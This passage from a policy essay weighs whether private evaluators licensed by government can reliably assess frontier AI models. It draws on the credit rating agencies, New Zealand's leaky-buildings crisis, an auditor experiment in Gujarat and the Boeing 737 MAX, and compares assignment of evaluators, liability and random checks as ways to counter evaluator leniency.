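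Banks chose which rating agencies to hire, and the agencies depended on them for income. SB 813 bans payments that depend on the result of an audit, but such a ban wouldn't have removed the agencies' conflict of interest, because a bank that disliked a rating could take its next deal to another agency. A developer could likewise take its next model to another IVO.

The agencies' mistakes also stayed hidden for years. While house prices rose, homeowners who couldn't afford their loans could often sell or borrow again, so even bad loans looked safe. When prices fell across the country, many securities failed together. Frontier AI could have a similar problem if evaluators use the same tests and one new attack works on every model they have approved.

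The comparison isn't perfect. Hadfield and Clark point out that the rating agencies had no formal government oversight and were shielded from liability for their errors, whereas their own proposal includes licences and audits for evaluators. In that respect, the crisis is evidence against a regulatory market without government oversight. But the rating agencies also had an easier job than AI evaluators would. They had decades of loan data, and investors could see a security's price fall before it defaulted, while there might be no such warning before an AI model caused a catastrophe.

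### New Zealand's leaky buildings

New Zealand combined a loosely worded outcome standard with private evaluators. Its Building Act 1991 replaced detailed local rules with a national performance code. The code required walls and roofs to keep out water that could cause damage, but let builders choose how. Builders could also hire private certifiers to check their work instead of local council inspectors.

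Builders began using untreated timber and new kinds of cladding, often on houses without overhanging roofs. Water got in behind the cladding and couldn't easily dry out. Owners often discovered the damage only years later, when the frame had started to rot.

*Weathertightness – Estimating the Cost* (2009), a PricewaterhouseCoopers report for the government, estimated that about 42,000 homes were affected, with a plausible range of 22,000 to 89,000. It put the total cost at NZ$11.3 billion, or about NZ$270,000 per home. By then, Parliament had rewritten the law, and councils were in practice doing the inspections again.

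In *Performance-Based Regulation and Regulatory Regimes*, the political scientist Peter May (2003) attributes this failure more to weak accountability than to performance standards in general. The code gave builders a great deal of freedom, but the government did too little to hold anyone accountable for the results. A looser standard needs a better evaluator, but New Zealand weakened oversight when it loosened the standard.

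Councils also approved houses that leaked, so private certifiers were not the only cause. Even if government takes inspections back, its inspectors won't know how a new cladding holds up over ten years when nobody has tested it for that long.

This case resembles AI more closely than credit ratings do in that evaluators had to predict how an unfamiliar technology would behave, and the failures appeared long after approval. A standard that told developers not to create an unreasonable risk of hospital attacks, and let them choose their own evaluators, would come close to repeating the combination. But houses leaked one at a time, so the government could have learned from the first few thousand that others were at risk, whereas many copies of an AI model can fail on the same day. AI releases are also much easier to re-examine, because an evaluator can simply test the model again, while re-examining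 a house can mean opening its walls.

### Can the government make evaluators stricter?

California's November report suggests that state officials should consider assigning evaluators to developers. Assigning them would remove the evaluator's extra $2 million in the earlier example, because the developer could no longer switch to a more lenient evaluator.

There is good evidence that assigning evaluators can help. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and measured some of the pollution again to check their reports. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that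 a factory met the limit, and the factories reduced their emissions. The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much assignment alone achieved. It also depended on taking a second, reliable reading from a chimney, which is much easier than rechecking a prediction about a catastrophe.

Assignment also takes away part of the market, because developers would no longer reward a firm for finding a cheaper method. The government would have to do that through its contracts, and the evaluators would become something like contractors to a central agency. This could still be worthwhile, because the government would get private engineers' knowledge of testing without letting developers choose their own evaluators.

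Public funding could serve the same purpose. A levy on frontier developers could fund a common pool for evaluators, so that none depended on a single client. California's report recommends a surcharge on the fees AI companies pay auditors, but the money would go to CalCompute, a public cloud computing project. That may help universities study AI, but it wouldn't make auditors less dependent on their clients.

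The government could also make evaluators liable for careless approvals, a liability that rating agencies largely escaped. Suppose the evaluator in the example would lose $100 million of its own money as well as its $50 million licence after a catastrophe. Leniency would then add 0.9% of $150 million, or $1.35 million, to its expected losses, which is still less than the $2 million it gains. An evaluator would probably run out of money long before it had paid for the damage from a national hospital attack. Compulsory insurance could make carelessness cost evaluators more, provided the insurer could tell a careful evaluation from a careless one. If liability became severe enough, evaluators might refuse to approve anything unusual or stop offering evaluations.

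Random checks would deter leniency more in this example. Suppose the evaluator approves one model a year, the government repeats one in ten evaluations, and the checkers notice leniency half the time. A lenient evaluator then has a 5% chance of losing its licence each year, an expected cost of $2.5 million, so leniency no longer pays. But if the checkers would notice only a quarter of the time, the expected cost falls to $1.25 million. Even with the $450,000 from the risk of a catastrophe, that is less than the evaluator gains by being lenient.

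The government therefore needs a team good enough to catch a skilled private evaluator's mistakes. The team can be much smaller than an agency that evaluates every model itself, but it can't be made up of administrators who only read reports. Hadfield and Clark accept that governments would still have to recruit technical experts and pay for robust oversight. They cite the Boeing 737 MAX, which crashed once in 2018 and again in 2019. The US Federal Aviation Administration had let Boeing do much of its own certification, and government inspectors had warned repeatedly before the crashes that oversight was inadequate.

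A crash or a large cyberattack could also lead legislators to intervene too much. Hadfield and Clark worry that politicians would then start dictating the methods that private regulators must use. Private regulators that expected this would have less reason to invest in better tests, and developers might not take the regulators' requirements seriously. Under California's proposal, the state would investigate after every emergency shutdown and update its safety guidance. Those investigations could show why an evaluator had missed the danger and whether other evaluators had relied on the same test.
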